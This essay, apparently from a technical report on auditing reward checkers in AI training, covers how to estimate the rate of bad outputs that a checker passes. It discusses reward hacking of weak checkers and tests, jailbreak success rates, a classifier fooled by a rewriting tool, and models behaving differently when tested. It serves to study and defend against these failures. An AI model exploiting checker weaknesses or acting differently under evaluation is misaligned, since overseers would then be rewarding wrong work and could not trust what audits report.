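If finding a miss costs $20 and a new kind is worth $1,000, the search should continue while the chance that a miss is a new kind is above 2%. At 5%, finding a new kind costs about $400. Böhme gives a formula for extrapolating the estimated chance. With Chao's figure of 6 unseen kinds, it suggests that the chance will fall to 2% after about 110 more misses. Those misses should include three or four new kinds.

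Adapting the search may have distorted this estimate, so the auditor should confirm it with a frozen search before stopping. If that search finds 150 misses and no new kind, the chance that the next miss is of a new kind has an upper 95% bound of 3/150, or 2%, by the rule of three. The auditor has to fix the number 150 in advance, because someone who keeps searching until a run of 150 contains nothing new will stop too early more often than the bound allows. If a new kind appears, the auditor should investigate it and plan another run.

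The rule needs a different measure when the search has found no misses, because f₁ and the estimate are then both zero. For fuzzing, Böhme counts behaviours instead of errors, such as the branches of code that each input reaches, and uses the chance of a new behaviour as an upper bound on the chance of a new error. For a checker, this works only if new kinds of miss lead to new behaviour. The wrong answer 10,001 takes the same path through a loose numeric comparison as the right answer 10,000, so counting branches would not reveal that fault. Planted faults are a better test. If the hunters find most of the planted faults but no natural misses, there is some reason to stop, but if they find none of the planted faults, the search needs a different method.

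Before accepting that a frozen search has found no new kinds of miss, the auditor should also plant faults and have a second team search with a different method, without access to the first team's results. If the second team soon finds new kinds, the 2% bound applied only to misses the original search could find, and the auditor should continue with the new method.

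## Why the yield of a search is not the rate among policy outputs

An auditor who has found 14 kinds of bad output that the checker misses, and has good reason to think few remain, still doesn't know what fraction of the policy's rewarded outputs are bad. The searchers chose which bad outputs to try, and the policy may produce those outputs often, rarely or never.

### Two factors in the rate

Suppose someone sorts every bad output into exactly one kind. Let πₖ be the probability that the policy's next output is a bad one of kind k, and mₖ the probability that the checker passes such an output. Adding up over the kinds gives

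P(bad and pass) = Σ πₖmₖ,

and dividing by the share of all outputs that pass gives the bad share among passes:

P(bad | pass) = Σ πₖmₖ / P(pass).

Similarly, if a share hₖ of the hunters' attempts are bad outputs of kind k, the search yield is about Σ hₖmₖ. The hunters control hₖ, so they can raise the yield by repeating whichever trick passes the checker most often, even if the policy and the checker stay the same.

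Suppose hunters try 500 wrong answers of one kind and 100 pass, so mₖ is about 20%. Half of the policy's outputs pass the checker overall. The search result is equally compatible with two very different policies:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it produces this kind (πₖ) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Outputs that are misses of this kind (πₖmₖ) | 2% | 0.00002% |
| Their share among passes | 4% | 0.00004% |
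| Expected number in a million passes | 40,000 | 0.4 |

Another 50,000 attempts would make the 20% more precise, but they would not help the auditor decide between A and B.

Even the 20% pass rate applies only to the examples the hunters tried. With Xin's loose tolerance, an off-by-one error passes exactly when the right answer is 10,000 or more. If 100 of the hunters' 500 problems had answers that large, 100 attempts would pass, which is 20%. But if only 1% of the policy's off-by-one errors are on such problems, the policy's mₖ is 1%. Splitting off-by-one errors into two kinds, by whether the right answer is below 10,000, solves this problem. mₖ is then 0 for the smaller answers and 1 for the rest, so all the remaining uncertainty is about πₖ.

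### What a found miss proves

A miss that a hunter constructs proves the checker has a weakness. It puts no lower bound on the rate of misses among the policy's outputs, because the policy may produce nothing like it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists effectiveness at identifying vulnerabilities as the advantage of red teaming. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, call this use of red teaming a kind of "existence proof".

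Misses found in a log are stronger evidence, because the policy did produce them. If hunters confirm 37 misses in a log of a million passing outputs, the rate of bad outputs in that log is at least 37 in a million. This holds however they chose where to look, because any misses they overlooked can only raise the rate. But the 37 must be separate log entries, and the adjudicator must be right about them. If 10 are actually good outputs, the lower bound falls to 27 in a million.

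The bound for the log is simply a count of confirmed misses, but a bound for the policy that produced the log has to allow for chance. If the outputs are independent draws from one policy, 37 confirmed misses give a 95% lower bound of about 28 in a million on the share of that policy's passing outputs that are bad. Training logs don't fit this assumption well, because the policy changes as it trains and produces many outputs for the same task.

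### What an empty search proves

Suppose hunters make 3,000 attempts and none passes. If the attempts are independent, the rule of three puts their average chance of passing below 0.1% with 95% confidence. This bounds Σ hₖmₖ, the average over the hunters' own mixture of wrong outputs. Most of the policy's errors could still pass if the hunters tried only wrong whole numbers and most of the policy's errors are wrong fractions that the checker always passes.

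Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes the general argument that a clean test puts no upper bound on the rate of harm in use unless the tester assumes some link between what the test samples and what happens in use. Harm could be confined to a region that the test almost never samples but that makes up nearly all of use.

One such assumption is that the policy produces no kind more than C times as often as the hunters try it, so that πₖ ≤ Chₖ for every k. If the hunters' examples are also typical of the policy's within each kind, then

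Σ πₖmₖ ≤ C Σ hₖmₖ.

If C is 10, the 3,000 failed attempts would imply that at most 1% of the policy's outputs are misses. But if the policy produces even one kind of miss that the hunters never try, no value of C is large enough.

Kaur also measured how far apart the two mixtures can be in practice by comparing two sets of adversarial test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. On one scale of textual similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real requests. Most of those requests were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't establish how close the tests are to real attacks.

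### How much an empty search should change someone's mind

An empty search can still be evidence that the checker is sound, if the search would probably have found a weakness. Kaur's formula for this compares two hypotheses about a model, that its risk is high or that it is acceptable. For a checker, the hypotheses could be that it has a serious weakness or that it has none. Let q₁ be the chance that a search reports a miss if there is a weakness, and q₀ the chance that it reports one anyway. After n independent searches find nothing, the odds that the weakness exists are multiplied by

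[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

In one of Kaur's illustrations, q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%. A single empty search divides the odds of a weakness by nine, so someone who started at 50% should put the chance of a weakness at 10%. If q₀ is 85% instead, even five empty searches divide the odds by only about 7.6. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, an empty search is no evidence.

Kaur counts an entire adaptive search as one trial, even if an expert makes a hundred attempts, each based on the results of the last. A second trial has to start afresh, with a different operator or random seed and no shared notes. Attempts built from common templates also count for less than the same number of independent ones. If 3,000 attempts come from 120 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between attempts from the same template, they are equivalent to roughly 880 independent attempts.

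To estimate q₁, Kaur requires a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous capability. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their tests succeed on them. Similarly, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found that a number of the exercises it reviewed did not fully report their findings or the resources they used. For a checker, the planted faults described earlier can serve as the positive control.

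Positive controls can also mislead if the target behaves differently when tested. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. A policy might do this, though a test suite can't, so fresh samples drawn from the policy during an audit may contain fewer misses than its training outputs.

The same formula shows why a search is poor evidence about rates. Suppose one hypothesis is that the policy makes off-by-one errors once in ten outputs, and the other is that it makes them once in a million. A hunter who reads the checker's code will find the loose tolerance equally easily in both cases. So q₁ and q₀ are equal, and whether or not the hunter finds the fault, the result should not change anyone's view of the rate.

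The number of bad outputs in a random sample does depend on the policy's rate, but the sample has to be large to tell low rates apart. Kaur calculates that 458 independent prompts with no harmful output shift the odds tenfold in favour of a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. For rates a hundred times smaller, the same shift takes 46,049 prompts.

### Attack success rates

Red-teaming studies often report an attack success rate, which is easily mistaken for the rate at which a system fails in use. Such rates can be hard to compare even with each other. Chouldechova and colleagues examine this for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to comply with a harmful request. They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison:

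- **Conceptual coherence:** it must make sense to compare the underlying probabilities that the two rates estimate.
- **Measurement validity:** each rate must measure its probability accurately.

The first condition fails if success is defined differently for the two rates. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported success rates of 89% for its new method and 31% for an older one. The new method drew 392 responses to each harmful request, and a scoring model picked the one to be judged. The older method drew one response per request. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another.

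If each response succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 98%. Researchers tested how much repetition alone can achieve by sending 160 requests to Llama 2, 50 times each, with no jailbreak and at a setting that makes its responses more varied. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88%, though with a somewhat different judge.

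The same arithmetic applies to a checker. If each attempt by a hunter has a 1% chance of producing a bad output that passes, 50 attempts per task will find one on about 39% of tasks. The policy earns its reward one output at a time, so the 39% is a poor estimate of the share of its rewarded outputs that are bad.

The denominator can also be unclear. Kaur discusses Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude 2 gave a harmful response on 4 of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to be counted, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, so the rate per response was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

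The second condition, measurement validity, fails if the judge makes different errors on different systems. Suppose a share α of attacks truly succeed. If the judge recognises a share t of the successes and wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the expected attack success rate is

tα + f(1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate of bad outputs, α, is 50% for two systems, and the judge is right on 80% of each system's outputs. On the first system, the judge flags 76% of bad outputs (t) and 16% of acceptable ones (f), so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, t is 90% and f is 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The second system looks less safe only because the judge makes different errors on it.

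Validity also depends on the test items. The earlier comparison reported success rates above 80% on two GPT models for ten requests that were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that complying with only one of the ten would clearly break the rules, and that seven were borderline and two were harmless.

### Vulnerable tasks

The share of tasks with at least one known miss, such as Rajan's 22.4%, also grows with the number of attempts. Each task counts once, no matter how often the policy exploits it.

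Suppose there are two sets of 100 equally common tasks. In the first, every task is vulnerable, but only to a trick that the policy uses once in a million outputs. In the second, only one task is vulnerable, but the policy uses the trick on it every time. The first set has 100 times as many vulnerable tasks, but the second has 10,000 times as many misses, because 1% of the policy's outputs across that set are bad and pass the checker, compared with 0.0001% in the first.

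A complete list of vulnerable tasks would give an upper bound on the rate of misses among policy outputs, since every miss would have to come from a task on the list. But a search can't establish that its list is complete, as Rajan's stronger attacker showed.

### Redwood's injury classifier

The time hunters take to find a miss measures how hard the checker is to fool, which also differs from how often the policy fools it. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured both in an experiment at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. They built a system to continue stories without injuring any characters. A language model read three sentences of fan fiction and proposed a fourth, and a classifier blocked any proposal that seemed to introduce an injury. The classifier corresponds to the checker and the story model to the policy,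 although the story model was not trained against the classifier. A miss is an injurious sentence that the classifier lets through.

The researchers trained a first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new one after each. In the first round, contractors wrote injurious passages by hand. In the second, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the passages that the classifier had missed. In the third, contractors used a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's score. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements, ranked by how far each would lower the score. The three rounds supplied 18,910 training examples, which replaced the same number of ordinary ones.

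The researchers used adversarial training, in which a model learns from the examples that fooled earlier versions of it. To measure its effect on ordinary data, they collected 100,033 new passages without looking for injuries, and labellers found 2,447 of them injurious.

| | First classifier | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes to find a miss, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes to find a miss, without it | 20 | 44 |
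| Misses among 2,447 injurious passages | 2 (0.08%) | 2 (0.08%) |
| Misses among all 100,033 passages | 0.002% | 0.002% |
| Estimated share of the filtered output that is injurious | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |

Adversarial training doubled the time to find a miss but did not change the number of misses on ordinary data. The miss rate, P(pass | bad), is 0.08%, while the probability that an output is both bad and passes, P(bad and pass), is 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

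The last row shows the percentage of passages that were bad among those the classifier let through. The first classifier also blocked 25.5% of the harmless passages, so about 72,700 passages got through, and two of them (0.0028%) were bad. Ziegler and colleagues estimated 0.0030% because they gave more weight to passages whose prompts seldom lead to an accepted sentence, to account for the real system drawing sentences until one passes. Their 95% intervals, 0 to 0.0070% for the first classifier and 0 to 0.0056% for the final one, overlap almost entirely.

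### Two thresholds and two misses

The classifier's score is its estimate of the chance that a passage is injurious. While the contractors were collecting training examples, they could submit any injurious passage that scored below 5%. For the evaluation, the researchers lowered the threshold to about 0.2%, the strictest setting that did not make the stories noticeably worse. The timed attacks with the tool used this threshold too, although the contractors' screens still showed the threshold as 5%.

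The timings with the tool and the counts on ordinary data therefore apply to the same filter. The training examples only had to get past a much weaker one, and the strict filter might have caught some of them. Much of the low miss rate also comes from the strict threshold, since the first classifier missed only two passages even before any adversarial training.

One explanation for the results is that training lowered mₖ for the kinds of passage that contractors write, but πₖ for those kinds is tiny in ordinary fan fiction. The test was also too small to detect a modest improvement. With two misses in 2,447, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 0.01% to 0.3%. An 80% chance of detecting a halving of the rate would require about 58,000 injurious passages per classifier, if each classifier had its own test set. Since only 2.4% of the passages in this test set were injurious, finding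 that many would take about 2.4 million labeled passages per classifier.

Labelling errors add to the uncertainty. The first two labellers disagreed on 391 of the ordinary passages, and a third person decided those cases. A few wrong decisions could easily have changed a count of two.

### The researchers' second look

Redwood published a reassessment in September 2022, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*. The researchers had aimed to build a system that never produced an injury, as far as they could tell, and they wrote that they had fallen well short. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random samples, and they regretted the positive tone of their first announcement.

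The final classifier could still miss flagrant injuries. After about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool, a team member produced a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, low enough to pass the strict filter.

The contractors' examples were mostly much milder, such as a remark implying that someone had cut a throat the day before. Their instructions were to push the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they worked near the border of what counts as an injury. Many also reused a few simple tactics. *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* suggests that the classifier may have learned to recognise signs of these rewrites instead of getting better at detecting injuries. If so, the doubled search time mostly reflects resistance to one style of attack. The researchers did not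 conclude that adversarial training fails in general, because their training choices could explain the weak results.

The attack was still a very efficient way to find misses. At a rate of 0.0030%, someone reading random sentences from the first classifier's filtered output would need to read about 33,000 to find one miss. Even at one second per sentence, that would take nine hours, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor using the tool.

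### When today's rate matters less

A low rate among today's outputs may not last, because training can raise πₖ for any kind of bad output that earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which are unrelated to anything in the output except its correctness, from systematic errors, which depend on some other property, such as the output's format or a keyword. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

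Suppose two checkers each pass 5% of the policy's wrong answers. The first picks that 5% at random. The second passes every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase, and 5% of them currently do. A random audit would find the same rate for both. But if the policy learns to use the phrase every time, the second checker will pass all of its wrong answers, while the first will still pass only 5%, whatever the policy learns. Zhang cites controlled arithmetic experiments in which systematic errors made training collapse and random ones did not, and the damage depended on the pattern of the errors rather than their overall rate.

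A rare kind of error can become common quickly once training reinforces it. If the odds of producing it keep doubling, 20 doublings take it from one in a million to about one in two. But training can't reinforce the error until the policy produces it. In a training run that samples 8,192 outputs per step, policy B from the first example would earn a reward for its rare error about once every 610 steps, while policy A would earn about 164 rewards per step. B's error might never become common, and in Zhang's runs even errors that the policy already made did not always become more frequent.

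Hard tasks are a particular danger because a low overall miss rate can hide how many of their passing outputs are bad. Suppose the policy solves a task once in a thousand tries and produces a miss equally often. Half of its passing outputs on that task are then bad, and sampling until one passes doesn't change that. Zhang cites earlier work on such repeated sampling, which found that checker errors limit its benefits however much compute is used. In training, half of the rewards on that task would go to the wrong behaviour, even if the task makes up too little of the log to affect the average.

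The auditor can often repair a weakness without knowing how common it is. Tightening a numeric tolerance, for example, takes one line of code and is worth doing whether the policy exploits the weakness once in ten outputs or once in a million. An estimate of the rate wouldn't identify the line to change, and it would go out of date as the policy trained.

Other decisions do require the rate. One is whether to make a repair that may take a lot of resources or may make the checker reject good outputs. Another is whether a finished training run rewarded too many bad outputs to trust the model. For these, the auditor has to estimate πₖ from the policy's own outputs, drawn with known probabilities.

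## Combining search with random sampling to estimate the rate

A search can reveal how a checker fails. A random audit can measure how often it fails, but this requires labeling many outputs when failures are rare. An auditor can combine the two methods by using the search results to split the log into a suspicious part and the rest, then sampling each part at random.

### From kinds of miss to detectors

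A detector is a program that flags passing outputs that may be a particular kind of miss. For the loose tolerance that Xin audited, it could flag every passing answer that doesn't exactly match the reference. For a checker that reads the first number in a response, it could flag every response whose first and last numbers differ. For a weak test suite, it could run extra tests.

A detector doesn't have to be accurate. If it marks a good output, the auditor may waste a label. If it misses a bad one, that output stays in the unmarked part, where a random sample can still catch it. But the detector must use little enough compute to run on the whole log, and it is most useful when it marks only a small part of the log.

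The auditor writes a detector for each confirmed kind of bad output, finalizes the detectors, and then runs them over every logged output that passed the checker. An output is flagged if any detector marks it. The auditor then draws one new random sample from the flagged outputs and another from the unflagged outputs, and an adjudicator labels both.

Freezing the detectors before drawing the samples prevents an error that can make the estimated rate too low. Suppose the unflagged sample contains a bad output, and the auditor then writes a detector that catches it. The unflagged sample now looks clean, but only because the auditor moved the bad output to the flagged part. The new detector may be useful, but the auditor has to draw a new sample to measure what it misses. The hunters' earlier candidates can't serve as that sample because the hunters did not choose them at random.

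### A log of a million passes

Suppose the log contains 1,000,000 passing outputs, and the detectors flag 4,000 of them. The adjudicator labels 200 random flagged outputs and finds 150 bad, or 75%, so about 3,000 of the 4,000 are bad. The adjudicator also labels 1,000 random unflagged outputs and finds none bad. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the unflagged outputs could still be bad, which is about 3,000 more.

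In general, if N₁ flagged and N₂ unflagged outputs have bad shares s₁ and s₂, then

bad share among passes = (N₁s₁ + N₂s₂) / (N₁ + N₂).

The best single estimate is 3,000 in a million, or 0.3%. A 95% interval has to allow for error in both samples. A simple method is to give each part's bounds a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so that the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%. At that level, between 67% and 82% of the flagged outputs are bad, or about 2,700 to 3,260. The upper bound for the unflagged part rises from 0.30% to 0.37%, or about 3,670 outputs. The total is between about 2,700 and 6,900, or 0.27% to 0.69% of the log.

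An auditor who spent the same 1,200 labels on a purely random sample would expect to find three or four bad outputs at a rate of 0.3%. If the sample contained four, the 95% interval would run from 0.09% to 0.85%. The combined method triples the lower end but reduces the upper end by only about a fifth. (The comparison leaves out the labels that the search itself needed.)

More labels help in different ways depending on where the auditor spends them. This table assumes that 75% of the flagged sample is bad each time and that the unflagged sample stays clean:

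| Flagged labels | Unflagged labels | 95% interval for the log |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 0.27% to 0.69% |
| 800 | 1,000 | 0.29% to 0.68% |
| 200 | 1,600 | 0.27% to 0.56% |

Labeling 600 more outputs in the flagged part barely changes the interval, because most of the uncertainty is about outputs that no detector flagged. Labeling them in the unflagged part instead lowers the upper end of the interval by a fifth. A better search can raise the lower end by finding kinds of misses the detectors overlooked, but only labeling a random sample of the unflagged part can show that few misses remain there.

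Each label in the unflagged sample stands for 996 outputs, so one more bad label would raise the estimate from 3,000 to about 4,000 and the upper end of the range to about 0.88%. The adjudicator could cause the same increase by mislabeling one good output as bad, and overlooking one bad output would lower the estimate by the same amount. Every bad verdict in the unflagged sample is therefore worth a second review, as are some of the good ones.

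### Weighting each find by its probability

The same idea works without dividing the log into parts. In importance sampling, the auditor draws outputs from a search that favours likely misses, then weights each miss by p(x)/q(x) to correct for that bias. Here p(x) is the probability of output x under the policy, and q(x) is its probability under the search. A miss that the search produces 100 times as often as the policy gets a weight of 1/100.

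After n draws from the search, the estimated rate is

(1/n) Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · miss(xᵢ),

where miss(x) is 1 if x is a bad output that passes and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions. The search draws x with probability q(x), so the average is

Σₓ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · miss(x) = Σₓ p(x) · miss(x),

and the right-hand side is the rate of misses under the policy. The q(x) cancels, so the favouritism has no effect on the average.

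The flagged and unflagged samples are a simple case. Every output in the log has a p of one in a million. A sixth of the labels go to the 4,000 flagged outputs, so each has a q of one in 24,000 and a weight of 0.024. The 150 flagged outputs labeled bad add 150 × 0.024 / 1,200, or 0.3%, to the estimated rate. An unflagged output has a weight of about 1.2, which is about 50 times the weight of a flagged one.

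For a language model's output, p and q are both products of the probabilities of its tokens, the pieces of words that the model writes one at a time. For an agent, p and q also include the probabilities of the environment's responses. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that these probabilities cancel in the weight because the environment responds in the same way whichever policy is acting, so the weight depends only on the agent's own choices.

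When people search for bad outputs, nobody can say how likely a particular contractor was to write a particular wrong program, so the auditor can't weight that program when estimating the rate. The auditor can still use it to build a detector.

### An unbiased estimate that is nearly always wrong

The cancellation requires q(x) to be above zero for every miss that the policy can produce. If the search never visits some region, the estimate leaves out that region's misses, and more draws will not correct the omission.

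A search that almost never samples a region is harder to notice. Suppose the policy produces two kinds of miss, A and B, each in 0.1% of its outputs, so the true rate is 0.2%. The search produces A half the time but B only once in a million draws. Each A then has a weight of 0.002, and each B has a weight of 1,000.

In 1,000 draws, the search will find about 500 As and almost certainly no Bs. The estimate will be about 0.1%, half the true rate, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.094% to 0.106%. About one such audit in 1,000 will find a B, and its estimate will exceed 100%. The average estimate over all audits is exactly the true rate of 0.2%, but almost every audit gives about half that, with a narrow interval that excludes the true rate.

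*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, a 2026 paper on language models, calls this problem under-coverage and explains that it can ruin an estimate even when the search finds more of the rare events than ordinary sampling would.

Long outputs make extreme weights more likely. If a search model makes each of 500 tokens 2% more probable than the policy does, it makes the whole output about 20,000 times more probable. Small differences between the two models at each token can therefore leave a few outputs with nearly all the weight.

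One protection is to draw some of the sample from the policy itself. If half the draws come from the policy and half from the search, the combined q(x) is at least half of p(x), so no weight can exceed 2. Corso and colleagues call this defensive importance sampling and note that it limits the worst-case variance. In the example, 500 draws from the policy would have about a 40% chance of including a B, and the auditor would no longer report such a narrow interval around the wrong answer. The unflagged sample in the combined audit serves the same purpose.

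### Crashing cars and falling robots

Importance sampling is much older than modern AI. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) was an influential application to trained agents that aimed to find and measure rare catastrophic failures. One agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a simulated human body and failed if the body fell. The evaluator could choose the starting conditions, which were the shape of the track for the car and the position of the joints for the body.

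The fully trained humanoid agent failed about once in 110,000 runs, too rarely to train a failure predictor on its failures alone. Uesato and colleagues instead used failures by earlier, weaker versions of the same agent to train a predictor that estimated the chance of failure from each starting condition. To find failures, they drew many starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

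To estimate the failure rate, they drew starting conditions from the usual distribution and kept each with probability √f, where f was its predicted chance of failure. A starting condition with four times the predicted risk was therefore kept twice as often. To correct for this selection, they weighted each observed failure by 1/√f and rescaled the total. Using the square root gives the estimate the lowest variance when the predictor is accurate and the result of a run is partly random.

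| Runs needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| To estimate the rate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The first two rows are medians over five agents. The last two give the number of runs needed to come within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. The predictor cut the number of runs needed to find a failure by a factor of about 200 for driving and 3,100 for the humanoid, but cut the number needed to estimate the rate by factors of only about 14 and 34. The reduction is smaller for estimation because an estimate has to cover all the ways in which the agent fails, not just find one failure.

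The method relies on weaker agents failing in ways similar to the final agent. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underestimates the chance of failure from some starting conditions, a limited sample will often understate the true risk. They suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the random result if it contains several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing needed for random testing alone.

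### Rare outputs from language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested similar methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The methods had to estimate how often a random input would make a given token the model's most likely next token. Wu and Hilton chose tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and found the true rates by running each model about 4.3 billion times on each of eight kinds of input. Each method then had only 65,536 runs to estimate these rates.

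Two methods used importance sampling, with the model's gradients guiding the search towards inputs that made the token more likely. Two others, called activation extrapolation, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values or output scores and calculated how much of it lay in the region that would produce the token. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat random sampling.

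Wu and Hilton point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator if someone can compute the weights. But if the search finds no example, the estimate is zero. They give the extreme case of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random.

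Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the benchmark in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that this failure is common on the rarest tokens, for which importance sampling often returned zero. The better of the two extrapolation methods avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks one very rare event into a chain of more common ones, each a step closer to the target, and multiplies their probabilities. Its estimates were less biased but varied more from token to token. The best method depends on whether underestimates are worse than overestimates, as they might be in an audit for catastrophic failures.

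Other recent work studies whole responses instead of single tokens. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) builds the search model by altering the target model's internal activations to make harmful responses more likely. It then brings the altered model closer to the original, which makes the importance weights less extreme. *Iterative Unalignment* changes the model's parameters instead of its activations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples rare completions by repeatedly proposing a change to a text and accepting or rejecting it.

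### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability that each test query leads a model to an undesired behaviour, even if no sampled response shows it. They then use the ten queries with the highest probabilities to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of queries.

The forecast relies on how the risk of the worst query, written as 10⁻ᵏ, changes with the number of queries. Each tenfold increase in queries tends to multiply k by the same factor. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a risk of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has a risk of 10⁻⁴, k has halved. The worst of 10,000 should then have a risk of about 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10%.

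Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, among other behaviours. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so they can change with the particular test set. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution.

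An auditor could treat each training task as a query and forecast the largest probability of a miss on any task. They would first need to measure the probability of a miss on each task they already have.

### The missing cheap test

All these methods require an easy way to tell whether the event has occurred. A simulator can register a crash, and a program can compare a token with the target or look for a keyword. There is no such test for a miss, because if there were, the designer could add it to the checker.

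Judging large samples is expensive. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million in all, and searched them for keywords. Rajan paid about five cents for each patch. At that rate, judging a million outputs would cost about $50,000, before any human review.

Wu and Hilton suggest formalizing a vague event by asking GPT-4 whether a program contains bugs. That makes the event easy to test, but the estimate then measures how often GPT-4 reports a bug. If GPT-4 misses the same bugs as the checker, the estimate will leave them out.

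Detectors can help estimate the rate of known kinds of miss. Importance sampling can estimate how often the policy triggers a detector, even if that is too rare to appear in a log, because counting flags doesn't require an adjudicator. The adjudicator then labels a random sample of the flagged outputs to estimate what share are misses. Estimating the rate of misses among unflagged outputs still requires labeling a random sample of them.

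### Predicting where a weak test suite will pay for wrong code

Uesato and colleagues used weaker agents to predict where a stronger one would fail. Zhang tested a similar idea on a reward checker, using an untrained model instead of weaker agents.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks under two different rewards, with five runs of 400 steps for each. In one set of runs, a program earned a reward if it passed the task's original tests, and in the other, if it passed the extra tests from MBPP+. Everything else was the same, including the random seeds and the amount of computation. Zhang wrote down the main comparisons before collecting the data.

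Zhang scored each task by the share of passing programs that failed the extra tests, using the 16 samples from the untrained model described earlier. A program counted as a suspect if it was rewarded in training but failed the extra tests. Across 216 tasks, the rank correlation between a task's score and its later share of suspects was 0.80, where 1 means an identical ordering and 0 means no relationship. Adjusting for difficulty barely changed the correlation (0.79).

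The audit therefore worked well for flagging whole tasks. About 15% of rewarded programs were suspects. Given the rates reported earlier (45.9% on flagged tasks and 2.1% on others), roughly nine in ten suspects must have come from the flagged tasks.

The correlation concerns suspects, though, and Zhang could confirm only 47.57% of the 2,821 as wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because suspects on the same task tend to get the same verdict. For predicting the share on other tasks, the 2,821 labels were only about as informative as 66 independent ones. Similarly, the interval in the million-output example describes only that log, and an interval for a new set of tasks would be wider.

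### Little growth and a small cost

Suspects made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. The share may not have grown partly because the reward rarely favoured wrong programs over right ones. When a group of samples contained both a suspect and a good program, each earned the same reward, so the reward did not reinforce one over the other. Suspects received all the reward only when every passing program in a group was a suspect. This happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, and that share did not grow either.

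Zhang then used the extra tests to score the models on 292 tasks they had not trained on. The models trained on the stricter reward scored 0.20 percentage points higher, with an upper 95% bound of 0.75 points. During training, the original tests had given 8.37 percentage points more reward than the extra tests. The weak tests thus made progress look better than it was but did little measurable harm to the models.

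The average could hide harm on particular tasks. On the 47 unseen MBPP tasks that the audit flagged, the models trained on the weaker tests did 1.60 points worse. Zhang treats this as exploratory because a few tasks accounted for most of the gap and a second model showed the opposite pattern.

The main results held for two other small models. For deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct, the rank correlation was 0.81 and 45.37% of suspects were truly wrong. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the figures were 0.70 and 62.78%, although Zhang examined those suspects less thoroughly. Runs of 800 steps on these two models also showed no growth. The DeepSeek runs could have detected a modest rise, but the Llama runs had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four percentage points.

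All three models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and all the training tasks were short Python problems. The longer runs used the same 250 tasks. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer tasks, and cites work that found the pressure towards reward hacking increases as tasks get longer. A large agent that can explore its environment might discover and reinforce misses that no untrained model would produce in 16 samples.

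### Dividing a labelling budget

How an auditor should divide the labels between the search and the random sample depends on the decision the labels will inform. If the aim is to find faults to repair, most of the labels should go to the search. A few confirmed examples of each kind of fault are usually enough. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would have removed about half of Zhang's suspects, although some of those repairs would be to the extra tests.

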